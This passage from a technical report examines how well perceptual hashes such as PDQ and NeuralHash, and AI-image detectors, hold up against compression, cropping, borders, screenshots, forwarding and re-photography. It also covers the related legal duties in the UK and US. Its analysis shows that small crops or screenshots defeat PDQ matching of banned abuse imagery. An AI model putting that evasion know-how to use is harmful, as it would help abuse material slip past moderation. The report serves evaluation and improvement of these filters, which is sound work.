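Anyone who relies on these rates should therefore note the date and the exact model, and repeat the test regularly. Rerunning the 990 neutral requests on unsafe pictures every month would cost about $11 a month for GPT and $39 for Gemini at the study's prices.

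## Matching known pictures after compression, cropping and framing

The filters in the previous sections classify pictures by what they show, and people can disagree about the right classification. Hash matching only looks for copies of pictures that someone has already reviewed and banned. A compressed or cropped copy of a banned picture should still match, unless the crop removed the part that got it banned.

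Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK's communications regulator, reports that platforms share hash databases for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content, and intimate pictures shared without consent. It contrasts perceptual hashes with cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies.

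Exact matching misses many known pictures because apps routinely alter them. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, point out that a police officer has to look at each altered copy the software fails to recognise. They estimate that such repeat exposures number in the hundreds of thousands a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is a perceptual hash that Facebook, now Meta, released as free software in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older hash called pHash as the main inspiration. It also explains that companies can compare hashes without the original picture, which makes hashes easier to share than pictures.

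The documentation for an independent version of the software, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), gives the steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
2. Blur it and reduce it to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values, whatever the picture's proportions.
3. Describe the grid as a mixture of wave patterns. JPEG does the same for each 8 × 8 block, but PDQ does it once for the whole picture and keeps only a 16 × 16 set of the broadest patterns.
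4. Find the median of those 256 amounts. Write 1 for each pattern above the median and 0 for each of the others.

To compare two pictures, the software counts how many bits differ between their hashes. The hashes 1011 and 1001, for example, differ in one bit. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of PDQ's 256 bits, because each bit has an even chance of differing. According to pkg.go.dev, Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer, which is 12% of the hash.

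Dalins and colleagues used 30 instead, but this makes almost no difference because distances between good hashes are even numbers. Splitting at the median normally gives 128 ones and 128 zeros, so for each bit that changes from 1 to 0, another must change from 0 to 1.

The software also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, because a nearly featureless picture produces an unreliable hash. Meta recommends discarding the hashes of pictures that score 49 or lower.

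NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 for finding child abuse material on its devices and later dropped, uses a trained neural network to turn a picture into a list of features, then converts them into 96 bits, whereas each bit in PDQ records one known wave pattern. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, changed particular regions of pictures and looked for a corresponding pattern in the hashes. He found one for PDQ and similar hashes, but the NeuralHash results looked like noise.

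### How many bits each edit changes

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, ran one of the largest public tests of these hashes. They took one million pictures from Flickr, removed exact duplicates, and compared each picture with 50 others chosen at random, about 50 million comparisons in all. They then edited a random 250,000 of the pictures and compared each edited copy with its original.

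The paper gives distances as shares of the hash. The table converts the averages to bits.

| Compared with the original | PDQ, out of 256 bits | NeuralHash, out of 96 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed JPEG | 2 | 1 |
| Picture enlarged to 150% | 6 | less than 1 |
| Picture cropped by 5% on each side | 83 | 6 |
| Picture with a black border added | 101 | 7 |
| Unrelated picture | 128 | 48 |

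On average, the compressed and enlarged copies are well within Meta's threshold of 31. The cropped copies are far outside it, although the crop keeps 81% of the pixels and many viewers would not notice it.

McKeown and Buchanan do not report flip rates at Meta's threshold of 31 bits, but a minimum can be calculated from their figures. PDQ's distances for cropped copies averaged 83 bits, with a standard deviation of about 14. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most about 7% of the copies were within 31 bits, so at least 93% flipped from match to no match with this crop. If the distribution was roughly a bell curve, well below 1% were within 31 bits.

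Some pictures also did much worse than the averages suggest. Heavy compression changed 114 of PDQ's bits for at least one picture, nearly as many as differ between unrelated pictures. Some of the pictures that did badly may be the featureless ones that Meta's quality score is supposed to remove.

Police data support the good results for compression and resizing. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 pictures from ten Australian child abuse investigations. When they converted the files to another format, all but about 90 (99.96%) still matched, and almost 95% kept exactly the same hash. Reducing pictures to 256 pixels on the longer side also left nearly all within the matching threshold. Much smaller thumbnails matched less reliably, and PDQ performed poorly on crops, which they note it was not designed to handle.

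The description on pkg.go.dev of a low distance for pictures "despite being cropped" is therefore too optimistic, though it holds for very slight crops. In an illustration in Cole (2026), *Similarity at scale*, a crop of 10 pixels changed 18 bits of one picture's hash, which is still a match.

NeuralHash did much better with the crop. If a platform allowed the same 12% difference as for PDQ, or 11 of the 96 bits, the average cropped copy would fall well within the limit. The platform would still need to allow some difference, because only 1.2% of the cropped copies and 49% of the compressed ones had exactly the same hash as the original.

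A shorter hash also leaves fewer bits to distinguish copies from unrelated pictures. The two closest pictures in the random comparisons differed in only five of NeuralHash's bits. They may have been near-duplicates, such as two shots of the same scene, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates.

### Why a small crop matters more than heavy compression

JPEG compression mostly removes detail that PDQ doesn't use. In the social network's 2,048 × 1,536 pixel copy of the cyclist's knee photograph, each of PDQ's 64 × 64 brightness values covers 32 × 24 pixels, or twelve JPEG blocks. Most of the rounding errors in those blocks cancel out when the software averages the area. The finest pattern that PDQ records repeats only about eight times across the picture, or once every 256 pixels. A bit flips only if compression moves its pattern's strength across the median, so the few bits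 that change mostly belong to patterns that were already close to it.

A crop leaves the remaining detail intact but moves it. After a 5% crop on each side, the software stretches the remaining 90% of the width over all 64 columns of the grid. The middle of the picture stays in place, but things near the edges move outwards by about 5% of the width. The finest pattern repeats every 12.5% of the width, so near the edges it is out of step by 40% of a cycle. At 50%, its peaks would fall where its troughs had been. The broadest patterns shift by a much smaller part of a cycle. This fits McKeown's later study, in which the bits for broad patterns were the most useful for recognising cropped pictures.

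A border has the opposite effect because it pushes the whole picture inwards. It also adds a dark frame, which directly changes the broad patterns. McKeown and Buchanan's border was 30 pixels wide regardless of the picture's size, so it took up a larger share of small pictures. The average of 101 bits might therefore be lower for full-size phone photographs.

NeuralHash is less sensitive to position than PDQ, probably because of its training. A developer can train a network to give a picture and its cropped copy similar features, but PDQ follows fixed steps.

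A higher threshold would not solve PDQ's problem with crops. If the distances follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the study, a platform would need a threshold of about 102 bits to catch 90% of the cropped copies, but about one in 1,400 unrelated pairs would also be that close. A platform checking uploads against one million banned pictures would then get about 700 false matches per upload. At 31 bits, an unrelated picture would almost never match by chance.

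### Screenshots and photographs of screens

McKeown and Buchanan did not test screenshots, so their effect can only be inferred here. The knee photograph fills only about 35% of a screenshot taken on an upright phone, so it would shrink from 64 rows to 22 in PDQ's grid, and the app's buttons and captions would fill the rest. This moves the picture's contents much further than a 5% crop does. The screenshot's hash would probably differ from the original's in close to half its bits, making a match very unlikely.

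Trimming the screenshot to the exact edges of the photograph leaves little more than a resized copy, which should match. But people rarely trim so precisely, and the crop result suggests that an error of a few percent on each side could prevent a match. A photograph of a screen has the same framing problem, and tilting the camera also changes the picture's shape.

NeuralHash might work better, since a border changed only seven of its bits, but that result may not extend to screenshots. The border was thin and plain, and a screenshot can surround a photograph with far more material. McKeown found that NeuralHash became noticeably less reliable when a second picture filled part of the frame.

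Screenshots could also cause false matches, because two screenshots from the same app share buttons and bars. McKeown and Buchanan compared unrelated pictures that all had the same black border. With Blockhash, an older hash that records the average brightness of blocks, the border reduced the average difference between pictures from 126 to 84 of 256 bits. A harmless screenshot might therefore be closer to a banned screenshot from the same app than chance would suggest. With PDQ, the average difference fell only from 128 to 123 bits, so false matches at Meta's threshold should remain rare.

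### What later work repairs

McKeown, Aaby and Steyven (2024) released an open-source tool for testing perceptual hashes and, in *PHASER*, used it to see whether some bits of a hash are more useful than others. They weighted each bit by how well it separated copies from unrelated pictures across six kinds of edit.

The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a picture is closer to its edited copy than to an unrelated picture. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The weights raised PDQ's average AUC from 0.918 to 0.969. Nearly all the gain came from mirrored copies, which some phones produce when people take selfies.

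The other five edits left little room for improvement. Each of them, including the 5% crop, must have had an AUC of about 0.99 or higher, because the average was 0.918 even though mirrored copies were close to 0.5. But an AUC of 0.99 is compatible with hundreds of false matches per upload, because AUC is based on comparing a copy with one unrelated picture at a time, while a platform has to compare each upload with its whole list. The high AUC for crops therefore doesn't show that PDQ could already recognise cropped pictures reliably on a platform.

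McKeown's 2025 study took the same idea further. Mirroring a picture keeps the wave patterns that are symmetrical from left to right and reverses the rest, so about half of PDQ's bits stay the same. McKeown arranged the bits in a square, compared the odd and even rows and columns separately, and used whichever set was closer. This raised PDQ's AUC for mirrored copies from 0.515 to 1.0. Platforms could adopt the method without recomputing their stored hashes. An optimised version took about one and a half times as long as ordinary bit counting.

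The new method did not improve matching for cropped pictures. On a much larger crop than the one in the 2023 study, PDQ's AUC was 0.527 with ordinary bit counting and essentially the same with the new method. A crop disturbs all the patterns to some degree, so no half is left intact for the method to use. NeuralHash had an AUC of 0.996 on the same crop with ordinary bit counting.

The border tests in 2023 and 2025 used different edits, so the better results in 2025 may not be an improvement. McKeown drew the border over the edges of the picture instead of adding it outside, so the picture itself didn't move, and PDQ's AUC was 1.0 before he changed anything. In a small test with an added border, PHASER also found that PDQ clearly separated the bordered copies from unrelated pictures. Neither result shows that the copies were within 31 bits of the originals.

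Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested an updated version of NeuralHash alongside PDQ and PhotoDNA. More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that McKeown and Buchanan had left out because Microsoft controls access to it. Most of the paper is about deliberate evasion, which they found harder than earlier studies had suggested if the altered picture still has to look good. An appendix covers ordinary edits to 1,000 pictures.

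JPEG compression never changed more than 20% of the bits in any of the three hashes, and resizing never changed more than 30%. Madden and colleagues conclude that all three are robust to both. For PDQ, though, 30% is 77 bits, about two and a half times Meta's threshold of 31. Resizing changed more than 10% of the PDQ bits, or about 26, in 27% of the copies, so some of those copies may have failed to match. Madden and colleagues chose the amount of resizing at random, which may explain why PDQ did worse than in McKeown and Buchanan's test, where enlarging pictures changed six bits on average.

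The update did not make NeuralHash robust to every ordinary edit. A vignette filter, which darkens a picture's corners, changed more than 30% of the hash's bits for 57% of the pictures. Madden and colleagues suggest training the network on edited copies to fix this. They did not test crops or borders, so it is unclear whether the updated version handles those as well as the first did.

The appendix's small sample is another reason for caution. McKeown and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and calculated the threshold at which PDQ's rates of false matches and missed matches were equal on shrunken pictures. With samples of 1,000 pictures, the threshold ranged from 59% to 83% of bits in common, and with 10,000 it ranged from 61% to 68%. They suggest using more than 100,000 pictures for consistent results.

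A platform that keeps using PDQ can still add the hash of each altered copy a reviewer finds, so that later reposts of that copy match. Someone must first find each altered version, which is a serious limit when many versions spread at once, as with the video of the 2019 Christchurch attack. A classifier may catch some of the copies that do not match.

### What the law asks of platforms

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate pictures published without consent, including AI-generated ones. A platform must remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Act does not define "identical", and how the word is interpreted makes a large practical difference.

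If "identical" means an identical file, a cryptographic hash is enough, and the duty doesn't cover a copy that an app has saved again as a JPEG. If it means an identical PDQ hash, the duty would have covered 23% of the heavily compressed copies in McKeown and Buchanan's test and none of the cropped ones. If it means that the copy looks the same to a viewer, the duty would cover nearly all the compressed copies, but a visibly cropped copy would still be hard to call identical. The person in the picture would probably have to find the cropped copy and send a separate request.

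The UK's wording is broader. Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act set out steps that platforms should take to meet their legal duties. In May 2026, Ofcom's *draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* (2026) added hash matching for intimate image abuse, which Ofcom says is meant to match attempts to upload "the same or similar versions of the image". Ofcom recommends that platforms use a hash database such as StopNCII, and expected the change to come into force in autumn 2026.

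A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) describes a "clear legal expectation" that platforms will use perceptual hash matching or "demonstrably equivalent tools" to stop people from uploading known pictures again. A cryptographic hash alone would presumably not qualify, because it misses every recompressed copy.

Ofcom has also tightened its rules on child sexual abuse material (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 16 November 2026). The new rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet.

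The word "similar" is open to interpretation. A picture with 5% trimmed from each side looks similar to the original to a viewer, but PDQ at Meta's threshold would miss nearly all such copies. A platform could therefore install the kind of tool that the UK government expects and still let most cropped copies through. According to Ofcom's 2022 paper, which is not a statement of policy, the right threshold depends on the context because some uses can tolerate more false matches than others. Switching to a different hash would help more with cropped pictures than changing the threshold.

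Whether two tools are "demonstrably equivalent" also depends on which edits a platform tests. PDQ and NeuralHash would look about equally good on compressed copies, but NeuralHash would look far better on cropped ones. A regulator that wants platforms to catch ordinary reposts would need to include crops and screenshots in the comparison.

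## AI-image detectors after forwarding, printing and re-photography

Researchers have directly measured how re-photography affects AI-image detectors, whereas its effect on perceptual hashes is largely inferred. Of all image filters, AI-image detectors have the largest known public tests on forwarded, printed and re-photographed pictures.

These results only partly apply to other filters. Most AI-image detectors depend on faint traces of generation in the pixels, while a nudity or violence filter depends on what the picture shows. If someone photographs a laptop screen showing a generated street fight, the new photograph still shows a street fight, but the screen's grid, the camera's noise and further compression may have hidden the traces. A violence filter would therefore probably lose less accuracy than the detectors did.

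### Twenty thousand pictures, forwarded and recaptured

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RRDataset, a collection of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. Most show subjects where a fake could do serious damage, such as war, disasters and public health, and the rest show everyday life. The researchers discarded generated pictures of the serious subjects if a safety checker flagged them, so the collection would be of little use for testing a nudity filter.

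They then made two altered versions of every picture. For the first, they sent the picture two to six times (4.1 on average) through Telegram, WeChat, Facebook, QQ, WhatsApp, X, Instagram and Tinder, often switching apps between sends. For the second, they scanned a colour printout or photographed a printout, a screen or a projection. Each of these four methods was equally likely, so only about a quarter of the second versions were photographs of a screen.

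The researchers tested 17 detectors. They trained nearly all of them first on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, and then on part of RRDataset. The table shows five of these detectors and GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. In the table, "fakes" are generated pictures.

| Detector | Fakes caught, originals | Fakes caught, forwarded | Fakes caught, recaptured | Real pictures passed, originals | Real pictures passed, forwarded | Real pictures passed, recaptured |
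|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.52% | 92.82% | 64.34% | 95.52% | 95.09% | 96.22% |
| DIRE | 89.72% | 90.34% | 1.42% | 98.25% | 97.87% | 98.89% |
| AIDE | 78.95% | 74.72% | 76.04% | 78.94% | 78.75% | 83.13% |
| GramNet | 81.34% | 79.49% | 79.45% | 74.65% | 75.69% | 62.02% |
| SAFE | 98.29% | 0.88% | 2.29% | 88.22% | 98.85% | 98.82% |
| GPT-4o | 96.30% | 79.41% | 69.23% | 92.68% | 90.01% | 76.92% |

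DRCT-ConvB had the best overall accuracy, at 89.59%. Forwarding hardly affected it, but recapture cut the share of fakes it caught by 29 percentage points. So at least 31% of the fakes it had caught as originals passed as real after recapture. The figure is higher if the detector also caught some recaptured fakes that it had missed as originals.

Of the 17 detectors, 14 caught a smaller share of fakes after forwarding, and 16 caught a smaller share after recapture. But a detector that withstands one may still fail at the other. DIRE caught as many fakes after forwarding as before, but almost none after recapture, so a test that used only forwarding would have made it look very robust.

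AIDE's accuracy changed least after recapture, which Li and colleagues credit to its use of CLIP features, which capture a picture's content and context. AIDE caught more recaptured fakes than DRCT-ConvB, but it also wrongly flagged 17% of recaptured real pictures, while DRCT-ConvB flagged 4%. Averaged over real and generated pictures, both were roughly 80% accurate after recapture. AIDE's accuracy changed less partly because it was much less accurate on the originals.

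### How a detector comes to call everything real

DIRE reconstructs the picture being tested with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that builds pictures by removing noise in steps, and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the input. The model should reproduce a generated picture more closely than a camera photograph, so a small difference suggests that the picture is AI-generated.

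After recapture, DIRE flagged 1.42% of the fakes and 1.11% of the real pictures as fake. Its accuracy on real pictures was nearly 99% only because it labelled almost every picture real. Averaged over both kinds of picture, its accuracy was 50.2%, about the same as random guessing.

The signal detection formulas used earlier for chatbot refusals can show whether lowering a detector's threshold would help. DIRE's sensitivity fell from 3.37 on the originals to 0.10 after recapture, so it could barely tell fakes from real pictures. Lowering its threshold would make it flag both about equally often.

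DRCT-ConvB's sensitivity fell only from 3.21 to 2.14. If its scores follow the bell curves that the formulas assume, a lower threshold for recaptured pictures would let it catch about 86% of the fakes while wrongly flagging about 14% of the real pictures. That looks worthwhile when half the pictures are fake, as in RRDataset, but less so when fakes are rare. If 5% of 10,000 recaptured pictures were fake, DRCT-ConvB would flag 322 fakes and 359 real pictures at the old threshold, compared with 429 fakes and about 1,350 real pictures at the new one.

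One likely reason for DIRE's collapse is that a recaptured fake is itself a photograph or a scan, so the file contains the camera's noise and the lens's blur. RRDataset labels each picture by its original source, which makes sense for a newspaper that wants to know whether an event happened. But a detector trained to separate camera files from generator files may well classify a recaptured fake as real.

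Another reason is that the real and generated pictures in training collections often have different file formats. Real pictures usually come from cameras and websites as JPEGs, while researchers often save generated ones as PNGs, which discard no detail. A detector can then score well in the laboratory by learning to treat JPEG damage as a sign that a picture is real. Consistent with this, *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) reports that slight JPEG compression made most existing detectors misclassify generated pictures as real, and suggests that earlier collections contained too little variety in compression.

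The weakness persists with a newer generator. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy pictures, such as posters and screenshots, made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best detector, NPR, performed excellently on the original files but caught far fewer fakes after JPEG compression. The generated pictures were PNGs and some of the real ones were JPEGs, so file format may have contributed to the drop here too, although the paper attributes it to NPR's reliance on fine detail.

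### Chatbots and people

Li and colleagues also asked 10 VLMs whether each picture was real or generated. GPT-4o had an overall accuracy of 84.09%, higher than every specialised detector except DRCT-ConvB. After recapture, GPT-4o made many more errors of both kinds, missing 31% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 23% of the real pictures.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified 85% of the original fakes and 95% of the real pictures. This is better than one would expect, given Anthropic's statement that Claude cannot determine whether a picture is AI-generated. But it missed 38% of the fakes after recapture, so Anthropic's caution seems sensible. Both models are old, and current chatbots may perform differently.

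Telling the VLM to ignore damage from forwarding and recapture and focus on the main content helped a little, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on recaptured pictures from 73.1% to 78.6%.

Forwarding and recapture also make fakes harder for people to recognise. The researchers split 192 people into two groups, one for everyday scenes and one for the serious subjects. Each person judged 120 pictures, divided equally among originals, forwarded copies and recaptured copies, on a good screen with no time limit. The everyday group identified 65% of the original fakes, 47% of the forwarded ones and 42% of the recaptured ones. The serious-subjects group identified 46%, 23% and 29%.

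Everyone then saw two example pictures in all three versions and took the test again. The share of fakes caught rose from 42% to 56% on average, and accuracy on real pictures rose from 78% to 82%. The researchers describe this as a remarkable ability to learn from a few examples. Practice may explain part of the gain, because no comparison group repeated the test without seeing the examples. The study used 240 test pictures in total, 120 for each group, so people may have judged the same pictures twice.

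The participants' answers do not match how they described their habits. When asked what they choose if they cannot decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the other group said "AI-generated", which the researchers interpret as a crisis of trust. Yet in the first test, the other group called only about 28% of the pictures AI-generated, although half of the pictures were. Participants may overestimate how suspicious they are, or they may seldom have felt undecided.

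### Why features tied to content survive

In *Simplicity Prevails*, a follow-up from February 2026, Zhou, He and colleagues used a much simpler detector. They trained only a small classifier on top of large, unchanged models that compute features from a picture, as CLIP does. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The models included MetaCLIP 2, a 2025 relative of CLIP that also learned by matching pictures to captions, and DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone.

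The researchers trained the classifiers on real pictures and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes, without adding any edited copies, and then tested them on RRDataset.

| Detector | Fakes caught, originals | Fakes caught, forwarded | Fakes caught, recaptured | Real pictures passed, forwarded | Real pictures passed, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 classifier | 93.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 93.0% | 79.1% |
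| DINOv3 classifier | 93.0% | 71.2% | 64.7% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 53.2% | 29.8% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| SAFE | 79.2% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 99.7% | 92.8% |
| NPR | 74.9% | 0.2% | 8.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |

The MetaCLIP 2 classifier caught about 72% of the fakes after both forwarding and recapture, while SAFE and NPR fell below 1% after forwarding. Zhou and colleagues write that SAFE and NPR also fell below 1% after recapture, but their table lists 6.6% for SAFE and 8.3% for NPR.

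DINOv3 was probably the better detector after recapture, although the paper names MetaCLIP 2 as the leader. MetaCLIP 2 wrongly flagged 21% of the recaptured real pictures, compared with 4% for DINOv3. The sensitivity formula gives 1.39 for MetaCLIP 2 and 2.18 for DINOv3.

The follow-up did not test DRCT-ConvB, so its tables overstate the new approach's lead. After recapture, DRCT-ConvB caught 64.3% of the fakes and passed 96.2% of the real pictures, almost exactly matching the DINOv3 classifier. After forwarding, it caught 93% of the fakes, well above DINOv3's 71%. But DRCT-ConvB, unlike the DINOv3 classifier, had trained on part of RRDataset. Such training can make a large difference. NPR caught 28% of the forwarded fakes with it in the original study and 0.2% without it in the follow-up.

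Features tied to content survive because they depend on larger structures than pixel-level traces do. Generators enlarge pictures as they make them, which leaves patterns in how adjacent pixels relate, and NPR looks for these by comparing neighbouring pixels in 2 × 2 blocks. If an app shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 800, each new pixel blends about 1.28 old ones in each direction, so the differences between neighbours now come mainly from the app's resizing. A six-fingered hand that was 200 pixels wide in the original would now be 156 pixels wide and still have six fingers. Re-photography could change the hand's colour and shape and still leave the extra finger easy to count.

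Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers tested the detectors on real photographs that had passed through an image generator's encoder and decoder, which preserves the scene but adds the generator's fine traces. The MetaCLIP 2 classifier flagged only 4% to 7% of them, depending on the generator, and the DINOv3 classifier flagged 0.4% to 8%. DDA, a detector trained to find these traces, flagged 68% to almost 100%. The simple classifiers apparently make little use of such traces, so edits that remove them affect these classifiers less.

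It is less certain where the models learned to recognise fakes. Zhou and colleagues think they learned from the web, which has contained many generated pictures since 2023, often with captions that say so. Without extra training, MetaCLIP 2 matched pictures from a collection of fakes most closely to the phrase "AI generated", whereas the original CLIP from 2021 matched them to words like "portrait" and "urban". DINOv3 was trained without captions, so the researchers compared its web-trained version with one trained only on satellite pictures. On a difficult test set, the web version detected 90% of the fakes and the satellite version 12%.

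The researchers go too far in writing that this "proves" the satellite model failed because it had never seen generated pictures. That model had presumably also seen few faces, rooms or streets from the ground, and it had about a third as many training pictures. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say they are not making a definitive causal claim.

Even if the explanation is right, the advantage may not last. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, warn that visible flaws are very likely to disappear as generators improve. *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) adds fine patterns back to the content features in a detector based on DINOv3. This detector had the best average accuracy on RRDataset of the methods compared, but forwarding and recapture still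 caused notable drops for all of them.

### What social networks do to an upload

RRDataset mixes eight apps and several rounds of forwarding, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single upload. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 pictures once each to Facebook, X and Telegram, then downloaded them and compared the files. The last column of the table applies the resizing rules they found to the photograph of the cyclist's knee.

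| Network | Resizing | JPEG quality | A 4,000 × 3,000 photograph becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | shrinks pictures wider than 720 pixels | 61 to 92, depending on the picture | 720 × 540 |
| X | shrinks pictures wider than 1,200 pixels | 87 | 1,200 × 900 |
| Telegram | shrinks pictures taller than 800 pixels | 85 | 1,067 × 800 |

X left pictures of up to 768 × 768 pixels unchanged. The researchers uploaded through the networks' programming interfaces, so posting from a phone may give different results. Networks also change their settings often.

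The Facebook limit is much lower than the 2,048 pixels in the account based on a 2016 study. At 720 pixels wide, the copy has about 3% of the original's pixels, and the wound shrinks from 400 pixels wide in the phone's file to 72. ShieldGemma 2 would then have to enlarge the copy to fill its 896-pixel input. The wound would be 90 pixels wide, as before, but blurrier.

The changes look small. The published averages work out to a typical error of about three to four steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values, but this was enough to destroy the evidence some detectors rely on.

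Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on unshared real pictures and fakes from two generators, then tested them on fakes from eight generators. The table averages their published results across the generators and the three social networks.

| Detector | Fakes caught, before upload | Fakes caught, after upload | Real pictures passed, before upload | Real pictures passed, after upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
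| CLIP-D | 93% | 91% | 97% | 94% |
| P2G | 91% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| R50-E2P | 85% | 65% | 98% | 91% |
| R50-ND | 79% | 76% | 100% | 97% |
| MISLNet | 61% | 70% | 98% | 61% |
| NPR | 60% | 12% | 99% | 100% |

Two of the generators made pictures small enough that X leaves them unchanged, which provides a natural control. NPR caught 43% and 41% of these generators' fakes before upload to X, and 43% and 42% afterwards. After upload to the two networks that did process the pictures, it caught 6% to 11%. The loss must therefore have come from the processing rather than the upload itself.

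Features tied to content evidently don't guarantee a steady detector. CLIP-D and P2G both use CLIP, but CLIP-D lost about two points and P2G lost 35. The researchers attribute P2G's loss to training without compressed pictures, which CLIP-D's training had included. However, the MetaCLIP 2 classifier did fairly well without training on edited copies.

MISLNet caught more fakes after the upload than before, but wrongly flagged 39% of the real pictures.

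People also crop pictures and repost them for years. Guillaro and colleagues collected 9,646 copies of 162 pictures that spread widely online, 87 of them real and 75 generated. Most of the JPEG copies had a quality between about 70 and 95. Roughly half the copies were crops, usually along one side or two opposite sides, and most kept more than 70% to 80% of the picture's width and height. These figures are also useful for judging other filters. PDQ, for instance, usually fails to match a picture after a 5% crop on each side, so it could miss many of the copies that circulate.

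The researchers ran six detectors on the collection. On one randomly chosen copy of each picture, the detectors averaged 63.4% accuracy, with real and generated pictures weighted equally. Using the copy with the earliest date instead raised this to 67.3%. Running the detectors on every copy and giving less weight to scores from badly damaged ones raised it to 70.3%. The collection has only 162 source pictures, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

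A laboratory version of the test, with 136,400 copies, shows the effect of repeated sharing more clearly. The researchers cropped, resized and compressed 1,100 pictures at random in up to five rounds. When they averaged each detector's scores for a picture's first-round copies, the detectors were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a single copy from any round. Most copies came from the later rounds, so much of that difference is probably due to the extra damage. The rest may come from averaging several scores instead of using one.

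A detector's verdict therefore applies to a particular file. Two fact-checkers using the same software on the same viral picture may get opposite answers if one checks a news site's copy and the other checks a screenshot from a group chat.

### Filming a screen

Only a quarter of the recaptured pictures in RRDataset were taken from screens, and the published results do not separate them from the printouts and projections. The best evidence on screens comes from video. *Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well deepfake detectors work on videos with moiré, the wavy bands that a screen's grid produces in a camera image. The deepfakes were videos with a swapped or altered face.

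The study used 401 real and 401 fake 10-second clips from five public collections. Each clip was played on four screens and filmed with two phones, an iPhone 13 and a Samsung S22 Plus, with the room lights on and off. This gave 802 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 12,832 recordings, or more than 35 hours of video. Some people film screens to get around copy protection, which often blocks screen capture, but many do it to share something quickly.

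The researchers ran 15 detectors and measured the AUC, here the chance that a detector scores a random fake clip higher than a random real one. The average AUC fell by 8.0 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the screen. The best detector fell from 95.0% to between 81.9% and 86.4%, and the largest single loss was 25.4 points. Lighting made little difference, about one to three points for the three detectors with published figures.

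Moiré may not explain all of these losses. Filming a screen also changes the colours, resolution and sharpness, and the phone compresses the recording. The study had no recordings of the same screens without moiré, so it could not separate moiré's effect from the others. AUC also does not depend on the classification threshold, so a detector could keep a decent AUC and still classify most filmed fakes as real if its scores had all dropped.

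Moiré added by software had a less consistent effect. The researchers tested two kinds on a subset of the clips with three detectors. One detector lost 21.4 points with one kind, while the other two gained 5 and 14 points. When the same clips were filmed from a real screen, the first detector lost 8 points, another was unchanged and the third gained about 4. These clips were evidently too few or too unusual to represent the whole collection. But the results suggest that artificial moiré is a poor substitute for filming actual screens, because two of the three detectors reacted very differently to artificial moiré than to filming.

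Removing the moiré made the detectors perform worse. The researchers cleaned the recordings with several neural networks built for the purpose, which removed most of the bands, but the detectors' average loss compared with the original clips grew from 10.1 to 14.7 points. This is probably because the cleaning also erased the small flaws around a swapped face that the detectors rely on. A nudity filter doesn't need those flaws, so it might benefit from the same cleaning, but the study did not test one.

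Another option is to detect the recapture itself. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a small model that runs on the user's device and checks for moiré, softened edges and uneven lighting. It identified recaptured pictures with 98.89% accuracy. The paper proposes using it to stop people from forwarding private pictures that they have photographed off a screen. An AI-image detector could also use it to return "cannot tell" for recaptures instead of "real", which would have been a far better result than DIRE gave.

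The model has trouble with good recaptures from OLED screens, which many phones now use. Tariq and colleagues say moiré is weaker on these screens, but the four screens they used were all LED or IPS displays. Photographing an OLED screen might therefore reduce a detector's accuracy less, but the photograph would also be harder to recognise as a recapture.

### When real pictures look generated

JPEG AI, a compression standard published in February 2025, causes detectors to label real pictures as fake, whereas most of the failures described so far involve fakes labelled as real. It uses one neural network to compress a picture and another to restore it. The second network enlarges its data step by step, much as an image generator does, and can leave similar traces.

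*Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues, 2024) tested nine detectors on pictures saved in the JPEG AI format. At the strongest compression, four of them wrongly flagged at least 96% of the real pictures as AI-generated, up from at most 16% before JPEG AI compression. With much milder compression, five of the nine flagged fewer than 10% of the real pictures, but one flagged 97%. If phones adopt the format, some detectors could flag a real photograph as AI-generated before anyone has edited it.

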